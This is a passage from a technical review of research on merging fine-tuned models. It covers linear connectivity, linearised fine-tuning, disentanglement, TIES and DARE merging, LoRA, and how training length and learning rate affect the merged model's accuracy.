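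Longer pre-training also helped when the models were fine-tuned on different tasks. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and another on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Each copy performed at about chance on the other's task. But with more pre-training, a wider stretch of the line between the two copies did well on both tasks, and after 60,000 steps no point on the line was bad at both. Merging experts requires this overlap, which here came from more pre-training with no change to the fine-tuning.

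### When leaving is the aim

So far, staying connected to the pre-trained model has been an advantage. If that model has learned something wrong, it can be the opposite.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) created such a case deliberately in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box, whose position indicated the correct class, to some CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks that learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned these networks for 100 epochs on the original images, without boxes, at several learning rates.

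At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box. The exception was a network trained with a box in every image. It had learned to rely only on the box, so fine-tuning had to change it completely, and a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate.

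From this and similar tests, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models cannot be connected linearly, even after reordering their neurons, they must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but the BERT groups are independent evidence for the conjecture. The converse does not follow, so two models that can be connected linearly may still work differently.

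The behaviour at small and medium learning rates is worrying for merging, because an expert can do well on clean data and still have a fault from pre-training. If every expert has the same fault, averaging them will presumably keep it, and the low learning rate that makes them easy to merge may be part of the reason the fault persists.

When Lubana and colleagues had only 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning, a large learning rate removed the model's reliance on the box, but accuracy on clean images was often poor. They compare this to training from random weights, which discards what was useful in pre-training along with that reliance.

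They therefore designed a method that leaves the basin without a large rate. It minimises the sum of three losses:

loss = L_clean(θ) + |1 − L_box((1 − t)θ + tθ₀)| + (1/K) L_inv

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is computed at a random point on the line back to the original model θ₀, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss there toward 1 on images with boxes, which creates a barrier. The third, where K is the number of classes, brings each class's average features on images with boxes closer to its average features on images without them. The next table shows the results for networks that had originally seen boxes in 60% of their training images.

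| Training on 2,500 clean images | Clean test images | Box in a random position | Image swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 0.001 | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning at 0.01 | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Barrier method at 0.01 | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| From random weights | 47.5% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

In the last column, a high score means that the network relies on the box instead of the picture; guessing would give 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning at either learning rate, the network does well on clean images but fails when the box is misleading. The barrier method almost eliminates this reliance at a learning rate of 0.01 and lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas ordinary fine-tuning at the same rate leaves most of the reliance in place.

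This partly answers the doubt that Sadrtdinov and colleagues raised. A model can cross a barrier and keep most of what it gained from pre-training if something guides it to a good solution on the other side. This case was easy because the original training and the fine-tuning used the same kind of images, and the researchers knew exactly which fault to remove. Lubana and colleagues did not merge the resulting models. A barrier between the fine-tuned model and θ₀ makes it risky to scale the task vector down, because any λ between 0 and 1 puts the model on the line between the two.

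## 2023–2026: fine-tuning a linearised model as a test of the argument

If task vectors combine well because fine-tuning stays close to θ₀, the ideal case is a model that stays so close that its output changes in exact proportion to the change in its weights. Real fine-tuning always moves further than that, but training a first-order approximation of the network instead produces the ideal case. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard did this with CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), and also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate already behaves this way.

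### A network that is linear in its weights

The linearised network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

where f(x; θ₀) is the pre-trained network's output for an input x, and ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the slope of that output with respect to each weight. The slopes differ between inputs but stay fixed during training. If a weight has a slope of 2 for some image, raising the weight by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the output, and raising it by 0.1 adds 0.2. Training such a model is equivalent to predicting from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the two inputs' slopes.

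Adding task vectors to the linearised network gives

f_lin(x; θ₀ + Σ λₖτₖ) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ λₖτₖᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

so each vector changes the output by the same amount whether or not the others are present. Averaging the weights of several experts gives the same output as averaging their outputs, which makes a soup identical to an ensemble. If the loss is a convex function of the output, as cross-entropy is, there can be no barrier between any two models, whatever learning rate produced them. (CLIP rescales the output of its image encoder, so this guarantee does not strictly hold there.)

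### Ordinary fine-tuning does not stay linear

Earlier work, including that of Ilharco and colleagues, had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning happens in this linear regime. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way on the usual eight image tasks, using Ilharco and colleagues' schedule, in which the learning rate peaks at 1e-5. They then put the resulting task vectors into f_lin. If training had stayed in the linear regime, the linearised experts would have done about as well as the originals. The team also trained f_lin itself, in separate runs with the same settings.

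The table shows their results for ViT-B/32. The last column is the average accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector, while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Lower is better in this column.

| Model | Accuracy after adding eight task vectors | Share of the experts' accuracy kept | Accuracy after subtracting a task's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
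| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linearised before training | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of the single experts' accuracy: 93% for ordinary fine-tuning, 70% when linearised afterwards, and 90% when linearised before training. The linear approximation therefore misses much of what ordinary fine-tuning learns. It also misses much of what makes the merged model work, since linearising afterwards lowered the merged model's accuracy by 14 points.

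A learning rate of 1e-5 is low for work on merging CLIP models, but it was not low enough to keep the network linear. This is a problem for the simplest version of the closeness argument. A much lower rate might have kept the network linear, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not try one.

The other half of the result supports the argument. At the same learning rate and number of steps, models linearised before training were more accurate after merging than ordinarily fine-tuned models, and they lost more accuracy on a task when its vector was subtracted. Merged accuracy was higher by 5.1 points for ViT-B/32, 5.8 for ViT-B/16 and 3.4 for the larger ViT-L/14. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less in a larger model, so ordinary fine-tuning is already closer to linear.

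Linearising does not always improve the merged model. With a vision transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet labels, the linearised merge kept 66.1% of its experts' accuracy, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the linearised experts were so much less accurate that the merged model was also less accurate, at 41.8% against 54.9%. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) found that linearised training was worse on both measures for T5-Large on seven language tasks. The merged model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and kept 79.0% of its experts' accuracy instead of 85.3%.

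### Weight disentanglement

Since the linear regime could not explain why ordinary task vectors combine, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, which they call weight disentanglement. It requires that each task vector affect the output only on its own task's inputs:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λⱼτⱼ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₖτₖ) if x comes from task k

On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, the merged model must give the same output as the pre-trained one. A nonlinear network can satisfy this condition. The condition does not guarantee good accuracy, because it only requires the merged model to match each expert (scaled by λₖ), and the expert may be inaccurate.

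To measure how far two task vectors are from this ideal, they use the disentanglement error

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = d₁ + d₂

where dₖ is the share of task k's test inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the predicted class. If adding the second vector changes 6% of the predictions on task 1, and adding the first changes 4% of those on task 2, the error is 0.10.

For ordinary CLIP models, the error was low near θ₀ and rose when the scaling coefficients went above 1. The low-error region was wider for linearised models and for larger ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use this to explain why task arithmetic works best with small learning rates and few steps. Their maps are only indirect evidence for that explanation, because they show the effect of changing the lengths, but not the directions, of task vectors that were all trained at one learning rate.

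### Why a linear model can still suffer interference

In the linearised network, the other tasks' vectors change the output on an input from task k by

Σ λⱼτⱼᵀ∇f(x; θ₀), summed over the other tasks

In a linearised model, these changes add up, but they are not necessarily zero. Suppose an expert's logit for the correct class is 1 higher than for any other class, and each of seven other task vectors reduces that lead by 0.2. Together they reduce it by 1.4, so the merged model gets the answer wrong.

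Iurada and colleagues therefore argue that linearising is not enough, and also require τⱼᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) to be zero for every input from another task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) similarly needs a second assumption to prove disentanglement for a linearised network, roughly that a weight that matters for one task's inputs barely moves during fine-tuning on another.

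The formula also shows that shortening the task vectors achieves little by itself in this setting, because halving every vector halves both the interference and what each expert has learned. In a linearised network, the balance between learning and interference depends on the directions and relative lengths of the task vectors.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also repeated the addition test starting from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. Linearised ViT-B/32 experts reached 27.8% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 3.8%, no better than the random network's 5.3%. Experts fine-tuned without linearisation fell from 48.5% to 5.5% when merged. The linearised models were linear by construction, so linearity cannot be enough to make task vectors composable, and whatever keeps the tasks apart must come largely from pre-training.

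A penalty during fine-tuning can also reduce the remaining interference. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a curvature-guided penalty to linearised training, based on a similar idea to Moayedikia's. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) tested this method on the eight image tasks. It retained 97.8% of the experts' accuracy after merging, compared with 89.8% for plain linearised fine-tuning.

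The penalised runs used a learning rate of 3e-4, thirty times that of the plain runs and the same rate at which Wortsman and colleagues saw the error rise between ordinary CLIP models. Because the penalty and the rate changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. But the result fits Sadrtdinov and colleagues' finding that a penalty can prevent most of the damage from a high rate.

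### Averaging weights and averaging features

Ordinary experts do merge, though, even outside the linear regime. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a looser kind of linearity that may explain it. If we average the weights of two experts, the features in each layer of the averaged model are close to the average of the two experts' features:

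f⁽ˡ⁾(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θᵢ) + (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θⱼ)

where f⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the features in layer l. They call this cross-task linearity, because it holds for experts fine-tuned on different tasks.

It may seem to contradict the failed linearisation test, but the two concern different things. That test used slopes at θ₀ to predict what happens at the expert, while cross-task linearity only compares points on the line between experts. Suppose a feature equals

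(a + b)² + a − b

where a and b are the amounts of two task vectors added to θ₀. The experts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the feature is 2 and 0. At the midpoint it is 1, exactly the average, because a + b is the same everywhere on the line. The linear approximation at θ₀ keeps only a − b, so it predicts 1 and −1 for the experts and is wrong about both.

Zhou and colleagues checked the relation on small networks fine-tuned on rotated digits or on separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and on published CLIP and T5 models. For each input, they compared the averaged model's features with the average of the two experts' features, and found that both direction and length matched closely. The two experts' own features pointed in clearly different directions, so the match was not just a result of the experts being nearly identical.

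They also tested whether averaged features are useful by averaging the features of two CLIP experts after the ninth block and feeding the result into the remaining layers of the pre-trained model. This hybrid did reasonably well on both tasks, whereas feeding in one expert's features worked only for that expert's task. Averaging therefore seems to preserve information about both tasks in a form that later layers can use.

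To find out when the relation holds, Zhou and colleagues varied the training of a ResNet-18:

- More pre-training, from 0 to 20 epochs, brought the features of the averaged model closer to the average of the features.
- More fine-tuning, up to 20 epochs, had little effect after the first epoch.
- The match improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data.
- Making the two fine-tuning tasks more alike hardly mattered.

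They did not vary the learning rate in these tests, but their theory suggests how it could matter. For a single output, they bound the departure from linearity by

½α(1 − α)h‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² + higher-order terms

where h is the largest curvature of the output with respect to the weights. As in the bounds on the loss, distance and curvature both matter, and a lower rate could help by reducing the distance.

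The relation has two limits as an explanation of task arithmetic. Applied to a sum of task vectors, it gives

f(θ₀ + λ(τᵢ + τⱼ)) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + 2λτᵢ) + ½f(θ₀ + 2λτⱼ)

At λ = 1, the right-hand side involves models twice as far from θ₀ as the experts, and these models are not guaranteed to work. The main tests used a coefficient of 0.4, which makes the doubled vectors shorter than the originals.

The other limit is that averaging features does not prevent interference between tasks. Zhou and colleagues derive an approximate form of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity, in which the merged model's output is a sum of one part per task. But their result does not require each part to be zero on the other tasks' inputs, and a linear model can fail to merge when the parts are not zero there.

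### Similar benefits from an ordinary network

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that linearised networks take two to three times as long to run as ordinary ones and about twice as long to train. Later methods are therefore designed to produce well-behaved task vectors with ordinary networks.

TaLoS controls which weights fine-tuning may change. The interference term τⱼᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) is small if the task vector changes only weights whose slopes are close to zero on other tasks' inputs. Checking this directly would require data from every task, but Iurada and colleagues, who developed TaLoS, found that the least sensitive weights are much the same for all tasks. When they removed the 10% of weights that were least sensitive on one task's data, the pre-trained model kept its accuracy on the other tasks too.

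TaLoS works in two stages:

1. Score each weight by its average squared slope, using the log-probability of the model's prediction as the output. About 40 batches of data are enough.
2. Freeze the 90% to 99% of weights with the highest scores and fine-tune the rest in the ordinary way.

On ViT-B/32, this raised merged accuracy from 71.3% to 79.7% and the share of accuracy kept from 76.9% to 90.7%. On T5-Large, where linearising had hurt, merged accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.1%. A ViT-L/14 run took 12 minutes and used 7.8 GiB of memory, compared with 41 minutes and 18.6 GiB for ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised training took 55 minutes.

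Most TaLoS experts also passed the linearisation test, but those for MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and traffic signs did not. Changing only a small share of the weights does not guarantee a good merge. LoTA, which instead updates the weights most important to the task, behaved less linearly. It reached only 64.9% on ViT-B/32, below ordinary fine-tuning, but outperformed it on larger CLIP models.

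Sommariva and colleagues instead proposed DELTA, which trains two copies of the model side by side, a linearised teacher and an ordinary student. The student learns the task while also matching the teacher's final features. At each step, DELTA scales both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the features, so the student learns to respond to scaling as a linear model would. DELTA also applies a curvature-guided penalty to both copies, computed from general data such as a sample of ImageNet-21k, so it requires no data from the other tasks.

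The next table gives their results for adding and subtracting the eight task vectors with ViT-B/32. All the merged models are ordinary networks except the two marked as linearised.

| Fine-tuning method | Merged accuracy, λ = 1 | Merged accuracy, best λ | Share kept, best λ | Accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 80.4% | 20.4% |
| TaLoS | 53.3% | 77.9% | 87.7% | 18.4% |
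| Linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% | 89.8% | 9.3% |
| Linearised, with penalty | 86.0% | 86.1% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 88.3% | 98.3% | 9.6% |

Adding ordinary task vectors in full gave 32.0%, well below the pre-trained model's 48.4%. DELTA needed no tuning of λ. It beat ordinary fine-tuning at the best λ by 8.2 points on ViT-L/14, 4.2 points on six language tasks with T5-base, and 17.1 points on fourteen image tasks. On subtraction, it did much worse than the penalised linearised model.

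A DELTA training step took 3.9 times as long as an ordinary one on ViT-B/32 and 3.6 times as long on ViT-L/14, and used about twice the memory. The finished model needs the same resources to run as an ordinary network.

DELTA also helps separate the effect of linearity from that of localisation, meaning that a task vector doesn't change the model's behaviour on other tasks' inputs. Sommariva and colleagues measured linearity by comparing the average of the eight experts' final features with those of the weight-averaged model, which is cross-task linearity applied to eight experts. Matching the teacher improved this measure most, while the penalty improved localisation most. Either part alone made merging work better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the penalty alone came closer to the full method, so localisation seems to matter more than linearity.

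Composability in ordinary models thus appears to require a weaker condition than the linear regime. CLIP experts trained at 1e-5 have already left that regime, yet they still merge, partly because of changes that the linear approximation misses. Merging them requires features that roughly average when the weights are averaged, and task vectors that have little effect on other tasks' inputs. A low learning rate could plausibly help with the features by keeping experts close together. It is less clear why a low rate would help with localisation, which depends on what pre-training has separated and on which weights fine-tuning changes. TaLoS and DELTA both improved on ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP while using the same learning rate, 1e-5.

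## 2025: longer training makes better single models and worse merges

A low learning rate limits how far an expert moves at each step, but a long run can still take it far from θ₀. Ilharco and colleagues had found that merged accuracy levelled off after a few hundred of their 2,000 steps, though only on two easy tasks. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of training at a fixed peak learning rate and found that merges got worse while the experts were still improving.

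### The same learning rate for more steps

Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the usual eight image tasks for 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048 steps, with a peak learning rate of 1e-5. With their schedule, Adam can move a weight by at most about 0.0013 in a 256-step run and 0.01 in a 2,048-step run.

Each merge combined eight experts with the same training length. Besides plain averaging and task arithmetic (adding the task vectors with one tuned λ), they used two popular methods that edit the task vectors first. One is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed to reduce interference. It has three steps:

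1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to θ₀.

If three experts change a weight by +0.004, +0.002 and −0.001, and the first step keeps all three changes, TIES averages the two positive ones and gets +0.003. A plain average of all three gives about +0.0017.

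The other method, DARE, comes from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). DARE sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes 0.01 with 10% probability and zero otherwise, which keeps its expected value the same. But the standard deviation is three times the original change, so longer task vectors also get more noise. Yu and colleagues found that DARE works when weights have changed by no more than about 0.002, as is typical of fine-tuned language models, but not when further pre-training has raised the changes to about 0.03.

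Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the CLIP experts' average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, while merged accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.8% with task arithmetic, from 75.8% to 73.8% with TIES and from 72.6% to 69.6% with DARE. Three newer methods, which split each layer's weight changes into separate directions before combining them, peaked at 83.7% to 84.6% and lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points by 2,048 steps. Switching to one of these methods therefore improved merged accuracy far more than stopping training early.

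The results were similar for T5-base on seven language tasks, trained at a constant learning rate of 1e-4. The experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% between 256 and 2,048 steps, while task arithmetic fell from 73.7% to 70.1% and TIES from 75.7% to 72.2%. Task arithmetic on the shorter-trained experts therefore beat TIES on the longer-trained ones. The pattern also held for larger CLIP and T5 models, with up to three billion weights. The worst case was BERT trained at 2e-5, where TIES peaked at 69.0% after 32 steps and then fell to 58.5%.

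Longer task vectors alone can't explain these declines, because Horoi and colleagues tuned the scaling coefficient again for every training length.

Plain averaging was the exception, doing best after 2,048 steps with CLIP (65.9%) and after 1,024 with T5 (65.2%), though it was worse than the other methods throughout. One likely reason is that averaging eight experts fixes λ at 1/8. Task arithmetic did clearly better with a tuned λ, which suggests that 1/8 is too small. Longer training partly makes up for the small λ by making the task vectors longer.

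### Merging LoRA updates

Many people fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and learns a small update for each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (a/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is small, and a is a fixed multiplier. For a 768 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 589,824 numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 12,288, or about 2% as many.

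The product (a/r)BA is an ordinary weight change, so the usual merging methods apply to it. Averaging the A and B matrices separately is not equivalent. For two experts it gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

which halves the weight of each expert's own update and adds two products that neither expert learned.

Horoi and colleagues added LoRA at rank 8 to every linear layer of the CLIP model, merged the products, and found much larger losses from long training:

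| Method | Best merged accuracy | Steps at the best | Accuracy at 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.4% | 128 | 60.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 67.0% | 128 | 61.1% |
| TIES | 66.9% | 128 | 50.7% |
| DARE | 64.7% | 64 | 58.8% |

TIES lost about 16 points and ended up barely above the pre-trained model's 48%, although the experts had improved by about a point. With T5, even plain averaging got worse. TIES lost 9.9 points and the other methods lost between 2.2 and 4.6.

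Training few parameters evidently does not make experts easy to merge. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) suggests that LoRA confines each task to a few directions, so different tasks are more likely to compete for the same ones. Consistent with this, Horoi and colleagues found that, across ranks from 16 to 256, higher ranks gave better merges at every training length and a smaller decline from long training. The learning rate may also have contributed to the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs with CLIP used 1e-4 instead of 1e-5, although rates for LoRA's A and B matrices are not directly comparable with rates for the full weights.

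### Do experts memorise too much?

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. They scored each training image's difficulty by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer after 32 steps, averaged over ten runs. Models learned the easy images almost at once. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss and so dominated the rest of training.

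To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models on each dataset and left out a different selection of 90 images each time. The memorisation score of an image x is

mem(x) = average confidence in the correct class when x is in the training set − average confidence when it is not

The score for hard images rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048. It stayed at about 0.05 for images of medium difficulty and never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. This is good evidence that late training mostly memorises hard examples.

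The evidence that memorisation damages the merge is weaker. More than half of the images that the experts classified correctly but the merged model misclassified came from the hardest 30%. But a model's predictions on hard images usually have lower confidence, so almost any damage to the model would change those predictions first.

The measurements of interference are also ambiguous. The average squared change among each task's most-changed weights grew most, rising more than sixfold between 256 and 2,048 steps. It would rise even if all the task vectors pointed the same way, so it mainly shows that the weights had moved about 2.5 times as far. Over the same interval, the overlap between two tasks' most-changed weights rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.5%. The share of weights with opposite signs, among those that either task had changed strongly, rose from 7.8% to 8.0%. These figures imply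 that when two tasks both changed a weight strongly, the changes had opposite signs about 46% of the time at both lengths, so longer training apparently did not make such conflicts more common.

Horoi and colleagues also retrained the experts without the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of images, and the merges got worse each time. This shows that fitting hard images is not simply harmful, but it does not rule out the memorisation explanation, because hard images also teach useful things.

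If the basin explanation is right, the decline comes from loss barriers that appear as the experts move apart. Horoi and colleagues did not measure barriers, but they found that long training did not hurt plain averaging of fully fine-tuned CLIP and T5 models. Plain averaging puts the merged model in the middle of the experts, where barriers between them should do the most damage, so barriers are unlikely to be the main cause in these cases.

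The basin explanation remains plausible for LoRA, where plain averaging did get worse with longer training. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trained LoRA updates with a method that balances learning across layers and improves linear connectivity. Averaging these updates in LLaMA-2-7B gave 58.5% accuracy across tasks, compared with 47.2% for ordinary LoRA. This result fits the basin explanation, although the method may have changed more than connectivity. The two explanations are compatible, since memorising hard examples could move the experts apart.

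Longer fine-tuning also hurt when Horoi and colleagues combined LoRA updates in a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps the updates separate and chooses two of them for each part of the input. Even after 4,000 further steps of joint training, the model built from 2,048-step updates reached 85.1%, while the one built from 256-step updates reached 87.3%. However, *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* (2024) found that later checkpoints made better experts for such a model, especially in mathematics and coding. Stopping early may therefore not help on tasks where the experts are still learning a lot.

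### Stopping early

Horoi and colleagues also tested rules that set the training length for each task. For CLIP, the learning rate rises to its peak over 50 steps, and then the rule checks accuracy on held-out images every five steps. If accuracy doesn't improve for three checks in a row, the rule halves the learning rate. Training ends when the rate falls below 1e-7, which takes seven halvings from 1e-5.

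With full fine-tuning, the early-stopped CLIP experts scored 72.6% when merged with task arithmetic and 74.7% with TIES, about the same as the best experts of equal training length. With LoRA, they scored 68.0% and 67.1%, slightly better than the best experts of equal training length.

For T5, one early-stopping rule checks accuracy every 100 steps, stops training after five checks without improvement, and keeps the best checkpoint. A stricter rule checks every 50 steps and stops after three checks without improvement.

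| T5 training | Average steps | Experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 1,024 | 82.4% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| First stopping rule | 485 | 82.3% | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| Stricter stopping rule | 269 | 81.3% | 74.0% | 77.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison. Their experts were equally accurate, but the ones trained for less time produced a merge that scored over four points higher. For these tasks, ordinary early stopping would have avoided most of the harm that longer training did to the merge, without making the single models less accurate.

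### Task vectors as gradients

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* gives a theoretical reason to prefer short training, starting from plain gradient descent on the full dataset. After one step, the task vector for task k is −η∇Lₖ(θ₀), so adding the task vectors gives

θ₀ + λΣτₖ = θ₀ − λη Σ∇Lₖ(θ₀)

This is exactly one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, at a learning rate of λη, so merging at this point loses nothing compared with training on all the tasks together.

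The two procedures separate at the second step, because each expert computes its next gradient at its own position. Let θ_J be the joint model after one step. Expert k is then at θ_J + ηrₖ, where

rₖ = λΣⱼ∇Lⱼ(θ₀) − ∇Lₖ(θ₀)

Its next gradient is approximately the one at θ_J plus a correction for the curvature:

∇Lₖ(θ_J + ηrₖ) ≈ ∇Lₖ(θ_J) + ηHₖrₖ

Here Hₖ is the Hessian of task k's loss at θ_J. Adding up both steps for every expert gives

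merged model = joint model after two steps − λη² ΣHₖrₖ + terms of order η³

If the losses had no curvature, the gradients would be the same everywhere and the error would be zero.

An invented example with one weight shows the effect. Let the losses be ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 3)², with x = 0 at the start, η = 0.1 and λ = 1. The weight then takes these values:

| | First expert | Second expert | Sum of task vectors | Joint training |
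|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After two steps | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| At convergence | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The error after two steps is 0.04, as the formula predicts. As training continues, joint training slows down near its optimum, but each expert keeps moving toward its own optimum, so the sum of their task vectors overshoots. Setting λ to 0.5 would fix this case because both losses have the same curvature. With many weights and unequal curvatures, one λ generally can't correct every direction.

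For k steps at learning rate η, the paper bounds the main error term by a quantity proportional to η²k(k − 1)/2. Ten steps give 45η², and a hundred steps at a tenth of the rate give 49.5η², so the bound depends almost entirely on the learning rate times the number of steps. On this account, a lower rate doesn't bring the merge closer to joint training if each expert trains for proportionally longer. The bound is a worst case and leaves out the noise from random batches, which a low rate may reduce.

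In experiments on seven image tasks, experts fine-tuned for one epoch merged about as well as fully trained ones, so the growing error seems to have done little harm, although the theorem assumes full-batch steps and does not strictly apply to these experiments. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient on most tasks, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

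The paper's explanation differs from weight disentanglement, in which task vectors combine because each affects only its own task's inputs. If adding task vectors imitates joint training, it can work even when the tasks affect one another, because joint training finds a compromise between them. Under both explanations, experts closer to θ₀ should merge better, so experiments on training length can't show which is right. The results of Sommariva and colleagues favour disentanglement, since penalising an expert's effect on other inputs improved merging even though the penalty wasn't designed to shorten the task vectors.

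### A conflicting result from language models

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, repeated the test at Amazon Web Services with Qwen 3.5 language models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. They trained LoRA experts on mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, using rank 16 and a learning rate of 2e-4, held constant after warm-up. For each expert, they found T*, the training step with the lowest loss on held-out data, and saved checkpoints from a quarter of T* to five times T*.

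Long training now hurt plain averaging most. Averaging did best with experts trained for T* or less, and at five times T* it had lost 14 to 23 points on average. On mathematics, the merged 4B model fell from 64.8% to 20.3%. TIES, which long training had hurt most in the LoRA experiments with CLIP and T5, instead gained 2.5 to 8.7 points over its accuracy at T*. DARE combined with TIES changed less, but also tended to do better with longer training.

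Kozodoi and colleagues compare this with a random forest, which averages many overfitted decision trees so that their individual errors cancel. They hypothesize that longer training gives each expert more task knowledge but also more noise, and that TIES filters out much of the noise.

They conclude that training experts well past T* and merging them with TIES, or with DARE and TIES, gives the best models at every size. Their own results don't support this for the two larger models:

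| Method | 2B at T* | 2B best | 4B at T* | 4B best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 33.5% | 40.5% | 48.1% | 54.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 39.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| TIES | 36.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| DARE with TIES | 34.7% | 37.0% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Greedy soup | 36.6% | 44.1% | 56.3% | 61.1% |

Task arithmetic beat TIES in all four columns. The "best" figures overstate the results because they use a different training length for each subject, so no single merged model reached those averages. Measuring from T* can also exaggerate the gain. On mathematics, the 4B TIES merge scored 60.3% at a quarter of T*, 54.9% at T* and 66.7% at three times T*, while the model scored 61.6% before fine-tuning.

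Safety training showed a similar split. With 4B models, the TIES merge refused 53.5% of harmful requests at T* and 68.5% at three times T*, while plain averaging never exceeded 25.5%. But with 2B models, the TIES merge's refusals fell from 36.0% to 16.5% over the same range, so following the general advice there would have made the merged model less safe.

It is unclear why TIES behaved so differently in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments than in Horoi and colleagues'. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their higher LoRA rank, larger models and constant learning rate. Rank alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Horoi and colleagues included rank 16 in their CLIP tests and found that higher ranks reduced the decline but did not reverse it. A constant learning rate alone can't explain it either, because their T5 models also had one. The type of model and the tuning of TIES may matter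 more. Horoi and colleagues tuned how much TIES trims and how much it scales the result for every merge, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues always kept half of each task vector.

Kozodoi and colleagues also measured barriers between pairs of experts. These rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, so the researchers conclude that the experts had not left the basin. That reading is generous, because if the loss is the usual negative log-probability per token, a rise of 0.35 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. However, they used the older definition of the barrier, which can overstate it for experts on different tasks. The barriers rise as plain averaging gets worse, as the basin explanation predicts, but they can't explain why TIES improved.

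All the Qwen experts were trained at the same learning rate, so the best training length may differ at another. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that language models fine-tuned to the same loss with large and small learning rates end up qualitatively different. Matching experts by loss therefore does not remove the effect of the learning rate.

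## 2025–2026: experiments that vary the learning rate disagree

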